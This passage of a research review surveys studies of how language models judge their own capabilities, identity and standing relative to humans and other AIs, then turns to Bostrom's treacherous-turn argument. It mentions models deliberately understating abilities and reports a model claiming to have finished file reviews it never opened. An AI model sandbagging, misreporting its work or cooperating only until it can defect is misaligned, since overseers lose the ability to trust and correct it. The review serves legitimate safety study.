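Accuracy is a crude measure for the comparison without answers. Llama got 78.3% of the test questions right on average, so predicting "correct" every time would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions. The two models could have been equally accurate even if one had some extra information about itself.

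*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way such comparisons can hide privileged access. Models often get the same questions right. If Llama and Qwen can both answer a question, a signal inside Llama that it can do so will also predict Qwen's success, even though the signal is only about Llama.

They tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. For each model, they trained simple classifiers to predict from internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's own activity, and others used a different model's activity on the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activity gave little or no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

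The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the classifiers on these questions, because a retrained classifier could have succeeded by reversing the other model's signal. The model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons, but it still had no advantage on mathematics.

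Models seem to have some private information about their factual knowledge, perhaps because whether a model can retrieve a particular fact depends on its own memory. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may be easier for another model to recognise than whether the first model can retrieve a fact. However, the researchers used classifiers to extract the private information, and did not test whether the models use it when they judge themselves.

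### The dispute over introspection

Much of the wider debate is about a different test, concept injection, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced. Researchers add the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as a particular object, to a model while it is running, then ask whether it notices anything unusual and can name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best in that study, though the ability was highly unreliable.

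Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller concludes that the results are messy and that factors other than introspection explain much of the models' apparent success, but does not rule introspection out. The most promising candidates for introspection are proprietary models that outsiders can't examine internally, and Shiller argues that researchers with access to them should have to show that they differ from other models.

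Singh and colleagues found that the models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their internal activity from changes to the input. They suggest that the models' success may instead reflect a general ability to detect that something is odd.

Another reason for doubt is that developers don't train models to introspect. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* points out that pre-training rewards a model for predicting text that others wrote, and that knowledge of its own workings would help little with this. The essay also offers a simpler explanation for results like those of Binder and colleagues. A model can predict whether it would agree that Lincoln was the 14th US president just by considering whether he was. It doesn't have to examine its beliefs, because the same stored information produces both the answer and the prediction.

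This explanation fits the Second Chance Game too. A model might start to produce its usual answer and then suppress it because the prompt says to choose something else, without representing the answer as its own.

Supporters of introspection can reply that the training argument doesn't account for post-training. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected a moderate share of injected concepts with no false alarms. Models detected them best when acting as the assistant that post-training had shaped. These results are hard to explain as a habit of reporting that something is wrong, though a general ability to detect anomalies could still produce them.

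For self-knowledge of ability, the strongest reply is that privileged access doesn't require introspection in the full sense. Even the sceptical essay allows that a model could assess its uncertainty without any robust ability to introspect. It might do so from the consistency of its outputs, which Yax and colleagues studied. A model that delegates a question because its candidate answers conflict would be using information about itself, even if it doesn't represent that conflict as a state of its own. Ashuach and colleagues' work suggests that models have private information, and Ackerman's suggests that they act on something like it. No experiment has yet shown that a model's choices use information about its chances of success that another model could not have obtained from the question.

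Success on one test of introspection is also weak evidence of success on others. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy, but found limited transfer to other tasks.

### What inside information would add to a judgement of strength

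Privileged access would be most useful to a model when its abilities had changed or a task was new. Suppose further training makes a model much better at finding flaws in software. With inside information, it might recognise the improvement before there was any record of it, rather than having to try some tasks or read about its results first. Binder and colleagues found a small example of this in GPT-4o, whose predictions about its own behaviour shifted when that behaviour changed.

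A model that draws on inside information could also know something about its strength that its overseers don't. Even with every log of its past work, they might be unable to reproduce its estimate of what it could do next. If the model based its estimate on the logs alone, it would have no such advantage, and overseers with records from several models might even make better estimates. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the records of eight models, and it predicted their successes an average of 2.2 percentage points more accurately than predictors trained on a single model's record.

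The evidence so far suggests that any inside information models use to judge themselves is narrow. It appears when they recall facts but not when they do mathematics. Models also fail to predict their own behavior well when responses are long, and a struggle against capable opponents would involve long chains of actions.

A model doesn't need privileged access to judge its strength accurately. A chess player can learn from published ratings how likely she is to beat an opponent, without examining how she thinks. Similarly, a model could estimate its strength from test scores, logs of its work and information about other parties. That estimate would guide its decisions just as well as one based on introspection. Its accuracy would depend on how current the records were. This is a problem if models' views of themselves come more from text about older models than from their own performance,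 as *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) suggests.

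## Where models place themselves among AI systems

A model that judged its strength by published test scores would need to know which scores were its own. On 5 December 2026, Variengien published quick experiments suggesting that leading models don't know this. The experiments asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they thought they were, without a system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation). The models knew their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5.

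The models could name several candidates and give a probability for each. In an ordinary chat product, the system prompt supplies the model's name, but a model that a business runs through its own software may have no such prompt.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found much the same in ten older models. They asked each model "Who are you?" ten times. Nine models always named the right family, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half its replies. The models had more trouble with exact names. When GPT-5 had to choose from a list that included "gpt-5", it reasoned in one case that the name could not be real because OpenAI hadn't released such a model yet, which was still true when its training data ended.

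### Estimates on a scale of general capability

Variengien also asked models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into this single scale of general capability, and models score higher for doing well on harder tests. Only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

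Recent models underestimated their own scores. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. For comparison, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 169, and Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, scored 166.

Small differences on this index can correspond to large differences in capability. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of a model's time horizon. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. If that relation still holds, a model with a score of 166 that placed itself level with GPT-5, which scores 16 points lower, would underestimate its time horizon by a factor of about nine (2^(16/5)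 ≈ 9).

The similarity between the scores is a worse sign than how low they are. If every model guessed 15 points too low, adding 15 to each guess would correct them all, and their ranking would already be right. But if two models give the same number, adding a fixed amount to both still leaves them tied.

Some of the error might come from models not knowing the scale. A model could know that it can do a day's programming work without knowing what index score this corresponds to. Asking a model what percentage of its answers are right avoids this problem, but strong models often underestimate themselves there too.

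### What changed when models could investigate

Variengien then let models browse the web freely and write code to test their own capabilities. Their views of themselves barely changed. Most of the changes occurred when a model found its knowledge cutoff and inferred that it must be a model released after that date.

A model's knowledge cutoff is a weak clue to which model it is. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested models on financial facts to measure where their knowledge ends, and compared the results with the cutoff dates that companies publish. OpenAI's stated dates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are more than two months apart, but both models' measured knowledge ran to June 2026. A model that found this date by testing itself could not use it to tell which of the two it was. A model's cutoff also does not indicate its tier, since a company can train a small model and a large one on equally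 recent text.

Looking up scores online doesn't help a model much if it doesn't know its own name, because it can't tell which row in a table of results is its own. If a model sets itself a hard programming task and solves it, it learns that it can solve that task, but not whether last year's models could have done so too. To place itself on the index, it would have to take tests that other models have also taken and compare the results.

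### How older text could produce a low estimate

Variengien suspects that models judge themselves mainly by the older systems described in their pre-training text. During reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve very hard tasks over what Variengien puts at millions of attempts. This training makes successful behaviour more likely, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model that it can solve such problems. When later asked how capable it is, the model would rely on what it has read about weaker systems and underestimate itself. A large model and a small one that learned from similar text would also give similar answers, as Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 did.

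The weakest step in the argument is the claim that training leaves no usable record, because GPT-4o's predictions of its own replies shifted when training changed those replies. Those predictions were about short pieces of text, not success at hard tasks, so training may update only some kinds of self-knowledge.

Even fairly recent training text could mislead a model about its place among AI systems. A model whose data ends in June has read far more about systems from the previous two years than about those from May. Established names can also dominate models' guesses, as they did in Bai and colleagues' main experiment. The researchers collected 100 texts of about 500 words from each of ten models, then asked every model to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. The models were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. They attributed 97.7% of the texts to GPT and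 Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. Six of the ten models never named themselves as the author.

In their written reasoning, the models often associated good prose with GPT, Claude and, less often, Gemini. They also treated the suffixes "mini" and "flash" as signs of lower ability. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because it contained the construction "not merely X but Y". The text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model.

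Recognising an author is different from judging capability. Reputation can be a reasonable guide to which models are strong, but it lags behind new releases and attaches mostly to model families. If Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 know only that they are Claude models, Claude's reputation gives them no reason to rate themselves differently from each other.

If self-descriptions are generic in this way, more capable models should not describe themselves much more accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared twelve models and found no detectable effect of capability on the accuracy of their self-reports. The correlation was 0.48, which was not statistically significant, and 0.04 on a second measure. Twelve models are too few to rule out that self-reports improve with capability.

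### Facts that models know but say they don't

GPT-5 also underrates what it knows about financial history. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover the month-end share prices of 50 companies, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and statistics such as inflation.

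The researchers first asked each model to choose the correct value from three or four options. A separate question listed every value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model did not know and was guessing. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 facts. They excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they weighted the interest-rate questions so that always answering "unchanged" gave no advantage. Guessing would score about 27%.

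| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The claims in the second column cover all 2,226 facts, so subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough measure of underclaiming. In the last column, which is better evidence, GPT-5 chose correctly on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

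GPT-5's claims were still informative, since it was nearly always right when it claimed to know. It may have claimed knowledge only when it was very sure. On share prices, it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. The options were also about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough memory of a price could be enough to choose correctly. For example, GPT-5 said that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then picked the right figure, $55.51, as a person who half remembered the price might.

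The two small Qwen models made the opposite error. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy was not far above chance. The most accurate model claimed to know about half as many facts as these two, which were the least accurate.

A model's claims about what it knows also depend on how the question is framed. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict the same values with and without an instruction to answer as if the date were just before the outcome. With the instruction, the rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The model had the same information in both cases but described it differently, which is a reason for caution about any single self-report.

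### Reading a score and working one out

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge their general performance from different kinds of evidence. Eighteen models answered multiple-choice questions in 20 academic subjects, in 50 sessions of 50 questions each. The study compared each model's estimate of its accuracy in each subject with its actual accuracy.

When the researchers gave the models their true accuracy figures, all 18 repeated them exactly. So the low estimates on Epoch AI's index need not come from any difficulty with reporting a known score.

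Models often misjudged their own accuracy when given no figures or history. All nine models with accuracy above 90% underestimated themselves, while seven of the other nine overestimated themselves. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model with 95% accuracy can overestimate itself by at most 5 points but underestimate itself by up to 95. The largest errors are much bigger than this limit would explain. GLM-5.1's estimates were 37 points too low on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were 68 points too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates were low by fairly similar amounts in every subject, so it might have misunderstood what the number should mean.

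Experience often made the estimates worse. During each session, a simulated user replied to the model's answers. The user was an expert in three subjects and rarely gave a clear verdict on the others. Afterwards, the model read a summary of the questions and replies and estimated its accuracy again. For 15 of the 18 models, the new estimates were less accurate than those made with no history. GLM-5's average error rose from about 10 points to 43. For 12 models, using the average of the clear verdicts as the estimate for every subject would have been more accurate.

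A further test suggests that much of the problem was the quality of the record. The researchers gave three models a complete and correct list of which answers had been right. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then estimated their accuracy to within about 1 point, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, was still off by 16 points. When the researchers reversed a random 30% of the verdicts, the errors of the two stronger models rose to 28 and 24 points.

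Those errors are about as large as they would be if the models took every verdict at face value. A model that is right 93% of the time would appear to be right on 67% of its answers (0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3), an error of 26 points. The stronger models can count outcomes well, but they seem to adjust little for unreliable reports. In the contract experiment, the models received accurate results, but some still failed to learn from them.

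### Modesty, unfamiliar names and other explanations

Besides outdated text, low self-estimates may come from developers training models to be modest, since a chatbot that boasts is irritating and can mislead users. In the study of authorship, GPT-5 gave a similar reason when it denied having written a text, saying that claiming authorship without certainty was not "a good idea". Bai and colleagues suggest that companies may also train models not to recognise themselves, so that the models don't appear self-conscious.

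Modesty would explain why Fable 5.2 guesses low, but it would explain the similarity to Haiku 5.5 only if both models had learned the same stock answer. It also doesn't fit the weaker models in FinDendro and LADDER, which overrated themselves, unless developers have trained newer models to be more modest.

Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may know roughly how capable each Claude model is but mistake itself for an older one, which would explain its low score. A model could also deliberately understate its abilities, and we can't tell this from modesty or ignorance by a low estimate alone.

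An experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could describe a model to Fable 5.2 by its family, tier and release date, and ask it to estimate the model's index score. In half the trials they would say the model was Fable 5.2 itself, and in the other half that it was another model. If Fable 5.2's knowledge is outdated, both estimates should be too low by about the same amount. If it is being modest or deliberately understating its abilities, only the estimate for itself should be low. The researchers could then add recent scores for other models, which should correct an estimate based on old text but have less effect on one that reflects trained modesty.

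Researchers could tell Fable 5.2 its exact name but not its scores. If its estimate then rises, that would suggest it had been mistaken about which model it is. Rewarding accurate estimates might reveal whether it was trained to be modest, though a model with a strong enough reason to hide its abilities could forgo the reward.

### Low general estimates and high confidence in single tasks

These low estimates seem to conflict with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in every model they tested on programming tasks. The experiments used different models, which might partly explain this. But in Yin and colleagues' data, the same model can rate itself very differently depending on the question. The models in that study also stated their confidence in each answer as they gave it, so the researchers could compare those ratings with the general estimates for the same subjects.

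| Model | Accuracy | Error in general estimate | Calibration error for single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | 68 points too low | 5 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 94% | 37 points too low | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 23 points too low | 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 6 points too low | 3 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 3 points too low | 36 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 25 points too high | 26 points |

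For both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-3-8B, general estimates of accuracy did little to limit confidence in particular answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's general estimates imply that it would get only about a quarter of the questions right, yet roughly 95% of its wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 70%. Llama-3-8B's estimates of its accuracy were about right on average, but every one of its wrong answers came with confidence above 70%.

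A likely reason is that the two questions bring different information to mind. A question about general capability points towards what people have written about AI models. A question about one task points towards the task, which may look manageable because its difficulties are hidden. If the model makes too little use of accurate information about itself, each answer will stay close to its starting assumption:

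estimate = *w* × true value + (1 − *w*) × starting assumption,

where *w* is the weight given to accurate information. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and two models with index scores of 166 and 156 both start from an assumption of 150. They will estimate their scores at about 153 and 151, so both are too low and a gap of 10 points has shrunk to 2. Now suppose one of them solves 35% of a set of hard programming tasks but starts from an assumption of 80%. It will predict 71%. The same fault makes the model underrate itself on the index and overrate itself on the tasks. Moore and Healy's account of human misjudgement works in a similar way.

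This explanation also predicts that weak models will overrate their general ability, as several did in LADDER, and that strong models will underrate themselves on tasks they nearly always do well, as Claude Opus 5 mostly did in the program-rebuilding experiment.

In the same experiment, some models clearly made too little use of the evidence. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several attempts that scored below 50%. Two models that tried to rebuild the software that runs the PHP programming language both recognised that the work had gone badly. They still guessed scores of about 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5% on the hidden tests.

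The formula does not explain why the starting assumption for a task is so high. Perhaps models mostly practise on tasks that someone has solved before, or training rewards them for sounding confident. To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 to estimate their index scores and then predict their success on the same set of difficult tasks. If it is right, both models would give low index scores but predict high success on the tasks. A model's low rating of its general capability is therefore poor evidence that it will hold back from a particular task it is likely to fail.

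## How models compare themselves with humans

To predict whether it could prevail against people, a model would have to compare itself with them as well as with other AI systems. The most striking evidence on how models compare themselves with people comes from a number-guessing game.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, they will average about 50, so the best guess is about 33 (2/3 × 50). If they reason the same way and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they guess 22, it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the game's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their guess.

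A good guess therefore depends on how many steps of the argument the other players will follow. If they stop after one or two, 0 is too low.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model played each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials. The opponents were imaginary, so the guesses show only what the models expected of them.

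Kim counted a model as "self-aware" if it guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans, and no higher against models like itself than against other AI models. Of the 28 models, 21 met this standard. Their median guess was 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against models like themselves. The table shows the median guesses of eight models, of which the first four met the standard.

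| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seven models that failed were mostly older or smaller. Two of them, both versions of Gemini 2.0, did guess significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, but failed because their guesses rose again against models like themselves, in one case by only half a point. Counting these two, 23 of the 28 models expected other AIs to reason further than people.

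### Whether models put themselves on top

Kim concludes that self-aware models rank themselves as the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans. The evidence that they rank AIs above humans is much stronger than the evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs.

A guess near 20 is good play against people. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment in which 72 students played for money in groups of three. They guessed 29 on average against one another, and two thirds of 29 is about 19. In a group of three, a player's own guess *x* also affects the average, so if the other two guess 29, the guess that hits the target solves *x* = 2/3 × (29 + 29 + *x*)/3, which gives about 17. Economists have published results from this game for three decades, so a model could have learned from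 its training data how people play and guessed accordingly, without any opinion about its own rationality.

The game also makes every good player seem to rank itself above its opponents, because a player who expects the others to average 29 has to guess less than 29 to have a good chance of winning.

Kim's evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is that they guess lower when told their opponents are "like you". Twelve of the 21 models already had a median guess of 0 against other AIs and could not go lower. The other nine lowered their medians by 0.25 to 5 points. Kim reports eight in the text, but the full results show nine. The average guess also fell in 20 of the 21 models, and GPT-4.1's went from 5.1 to 0.9. The words "like you" seem to have had an effect, though usually a small one.

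That effect has other explanations. "Other AI models" could include weak ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which guessed 50 whatever it was told. A recent model could reasonably expect models like itself to reason further than a typical AI, and so rank itself above average but not at the top. A model may also infer from "like you" how its opponents think. If it is about to guess 0, models that reason the same way will probably guess 0 too, which makes 0 a safer choice even if it considers other AIs its equals.

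The exact wording of the prompts is also uncertain. Kim calls the opponents "other AI models" and "AI models like you" when describing the method, but "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you" in the results section. The difference matters because "advanced" already suggests that the opponents will reason well. Kim did not test other wordings and acknowledges that the findings may depend on the wording.

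Many of the models also seem to have overestimated other AIs. If all 28 had played one another and each made its average guess against "other AI models", the overall average would have been 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. The 13 models that usually guessed 0 would have guessed too low, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a median of 5, would have come closest. These models judged people fairly accurately, but they may have expected AIs to give the textbook answer.

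The students made a similar mistake. When Barak and Costa-Gomes told them that their two opponents were ChatGPT and Claude, their average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Most who guessed 0 said that the models would reason their way to 0 or would cooperate, but both models guessed 50. The drop in the average is less certain than the rise in zeros, because the students always played against people first and may have learned from practice. Still, people can also guess lower against AI, so a model's lower guess is poor evidence of self-awareness.

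Kim's result still shows that most of these models expected people to reason less deeply than AIs and adjusted their strategy to fit. To find out where a model places itself, researchers could ask it to predict the average guess of people, of several named models and of its own copies, then compare the predictions with real guesses. Even an accurate ranking would cover only reasoning, which is one component of power.

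### Trust in human experts and in algorithms

Expectations about a guessing game may not carry over to practical work. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease or recommending music. All eight trusted the experts more on average, by 5 to 31 points.

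The researchers then had the models bet on an expert or an algorithm. Each model saw ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes, and had to choose which one would make the next prediction. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. This time most models favoured the algorithm. Bo and colleagues' statistical analysis implies the following rates for a typical task.

| Models | Chose the better predictor when it was the algorithm | Chose the better predictor when it was the human |
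|---|---|---|
| Smaller model in each family | 78% | 31% |
| Larger model in each family | 97% | 68% |

The smaller models usually bet against the human expert, even when the expert had been right far more often. An observer would have expected them to bet on the expert, based on their self-reports.

Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude 4.5. On average, these models rated experts and algorithms almost equally trustworthy, and they were better at betting on whichever had the stronger record. Their bets still favored algorithms, but only slightly. Newer and larger models therefore seem better at using evidence about who is stronger, at least when given a short, accurate record.

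None of this directly measures how a model sees itself, because an "algorithm" could be a simple formula. In the 2024 experiments, the models trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain algorithm, so they did not treat all machines the same.

### Playing an expert or a layman

Xu and colleagues tried to measure overplacement. They asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate how many of ten questions they would get right, and separately to answer the questions. The models did this as themselves and then in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

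All three models were too confident in the role of an expert, compared with their confidence as themselves, and not confident enough in the role of a layman. Llama and GPT-4o also gave estimates that were too low in the role of a randomly chosen person, while Claude's were more balanced. A model that overrates experts more than itself is placing itself too low, but Xu and colleagues call this overplacement because they reverse the usual subtraction.

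The larger problem is that no experts or laymen took part. The "other person" was the same model playing a role, and its accuracy hardly changed between roles. Suppose a model expects to get 7 questions right as itself and 4 as a layman, but gets 6 both times. It expected a lead of 3 and had none, so its measured overplacement is 3. But if real laymen get 3 of these questions right, the model's true lead over them is also 3, and it has placed itself correctly.

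Some of the questions came from a test written by people who had a PhD or were working towards one, and most laymen would do badly on it. The models' low estimates may therefore have been reasonable for real laymen, even though they were wrong for a model playing one. So the experiment doesn't show that models misjudge their lead over real people.

### People and models predicting their own scores

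Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested people alongside models. Across five studies between late 2023 and early 2025, both groups predicted football results and Oscar winners, identified sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. In the last three studies, both people and models estimated their total scores twice, once after a short practice round and again at the end.

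The table shows the averages for the sketches and the first trivia set. The 22 trivia questions asked whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, so guessing would give about 11 correct answers.

| Task | Group | Actual score | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
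| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini's result on the sketches is the most extreme. It identified fewer than one in 20 but estimated afterwards that it had identified about 14. Claude Sonnet underestimated its score on the trivia questions, both before and after answering them.

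People's average prediction of their trivia scores was nearly right because guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low. Individually, though, people missed their own scores by an average of 3.5 questions. ChatGPT missed its own by an average of 3.4, nearly always in the same direction.

Across all five studies, the models' estimates of their total scores were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as accurate in 4 and less accurate in 7. The models did better on discrimination in 10 of 28 comparisons, about equally well in 14 and worse in 4. On the trivia questions in the table, people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, while the models' ranged from 0.48 to 0.65.

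People had a clearer advantage in learning from the task. Their estimates improved after the sketches and did not become significantly less accurate in any study. The average error in ChatGPT's estimates for the sketches rose from 1.5 to 3.7, even though it had just answered every item. Claude Haiku was the only model whose estimates improved both times Cash and colleagues tested it.

Cash and colleagues saw no sign that newer versions were better at judging themselves, although the tasks changed along with the models. They ran each model many times, and repeated runs of one model are less independent than answers from different people. The comparison therefore applies more to these particular models than to AI in general.

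A later study did find a difference between reasoning models and others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models then gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from official life tables. The correlation between stated and real probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

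Even so, the models as a group adjusted their estimates too little for difficulty, as people do. When an answer had to be within one year, they estimated a 34% chance of success, but the actual rate was 10%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, they estimated 81%, but the actual rate was 92%.

### Comparing one's own work with a person's

Testing for overplacement requires four numbers: the model's estimate of its own score, its estimate of people's scores, and both actual scores. Cash and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate people's scores.

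The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a 2026 study by the psychologist Don Moore. People and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the television game *Family Feud*, and then estimated their own and others' performance. The platform invited forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026, and Moore does not appear to have published the results yet. Moore's *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (2026) describes a separate study of overprecision, which means being too certain that an estimate is right.

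There is reason to expect models to differ from people in the overplacement study. Moore and Healy argue that people misjudge how they compare with others because they know less about others than about themselves. A model may instead know less about itself than about people, because it has read a great deal about how people perform and perhaps little that is accurate about itself. If so, it would underestimate itself more than it underestimates people on easy tasks, and conclude that it is worse than they are. On hard tasks it would overestimate itself more than it overestimates people, and conclude that it is better.

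The closest study so far to a direct comparison is *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), in which models and human experts rated feedback written by models or teaching assistants. The models rated their own feedback higher than the experts did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. If the experts' ratings are right, this is overplacement. For example, if experts give both kinds of feedback 7 out of 10, a model that gives its own 8 and the assistants' 6 has overplaced itself by 2 points.

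Models may favor their own writing because it is familiar, rather than because they have a high opinion of themselves. According to the study, models prefer text that resembles what they would write, whoever wrote it, so having one model judge another's work does not remove the bias. A model might undervalue a person's work simply because it reads differently, and the effect on its view of people would be much the same as if it had a high opinion of itself.

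### Why no single rank is correct

Even a perfectly informed model could not give one correct answer when asked whether it is better than people. In Cash and colleagues' studies, Gemini picked an average of 6.1 of 9 Oscar winners, compared with 3.7 for people, but a different version of Gemini recognised almost none of the sketches that people found fairly easy.

The strongest recent models are far more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a player learns to solve unfamiliar environments. The model also scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

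Other models from 2026 have failed at work that mainly requires care. In file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 5 often left files unopened and then claimed to have completed the review. The tests had no human comparison group, but few employers would accept this from a professional auditor.

The answer also depends on which people the model is compared with. The human baseline in a test may be a typical volunteer, a specialist, or a team with plenty of time and good tools. Bo and colleagues' experts, for example, are a very different baseline from Cash and colleagues' online volunteers.

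Weaknesses matter more when a job has many steps. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 20% chance of completing the tenth, while a person has an 85% chance at every step. The model is better at nine of the ten steps, but its chance of finishing the whole job is 18% (0.99⁹ × 0.2), and the person's is 20% (0.85¹⁰). A model that judged itself by the number of skills in which it beats people would wrongly predict that it was more likely to finish the job.

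General self-descriptions leave out this kind of detail. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all the models rated themselves towards the "knowledgeable" and "competent" ends of the scales, although such models still state falsehoods with confidence. The study took many of its traits from developers' descriptions of their models or the principles behind them, so the models may partly have been describing how their developers want them to behave.

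Developers could tell a model how its abilities compare with those of humans, in training or in the system prompt. Saying that it outperforms professionals at some tasks and falls short of them at others would be accurate but would not help it decide whether to attempt a particular task. It would need its own results on that kind of task and the results of the people it might compete with.

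## What errors about one's own strength do to cooperation that depends on it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument that an AI might cooperate only because it is weak. He imagines a period in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, so people come to see smarter systems as safer. Developers test a new AI in a closed environment, find that it behaves well, and release it. But if its goals conflict with theirs, it has a reason to cooperate only while they can still stop it. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the AI's change in behavior once they no longer can.

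An AI that cooperates only while it is weak would pass the same tests as one that values cooperation for its own sake, but only the first needs some indication of its own strength. If that indication is wrong, the AI can stop cooperating earlier or later than it otherwise would, or never stop.

### The point at which breaking an agreement pays

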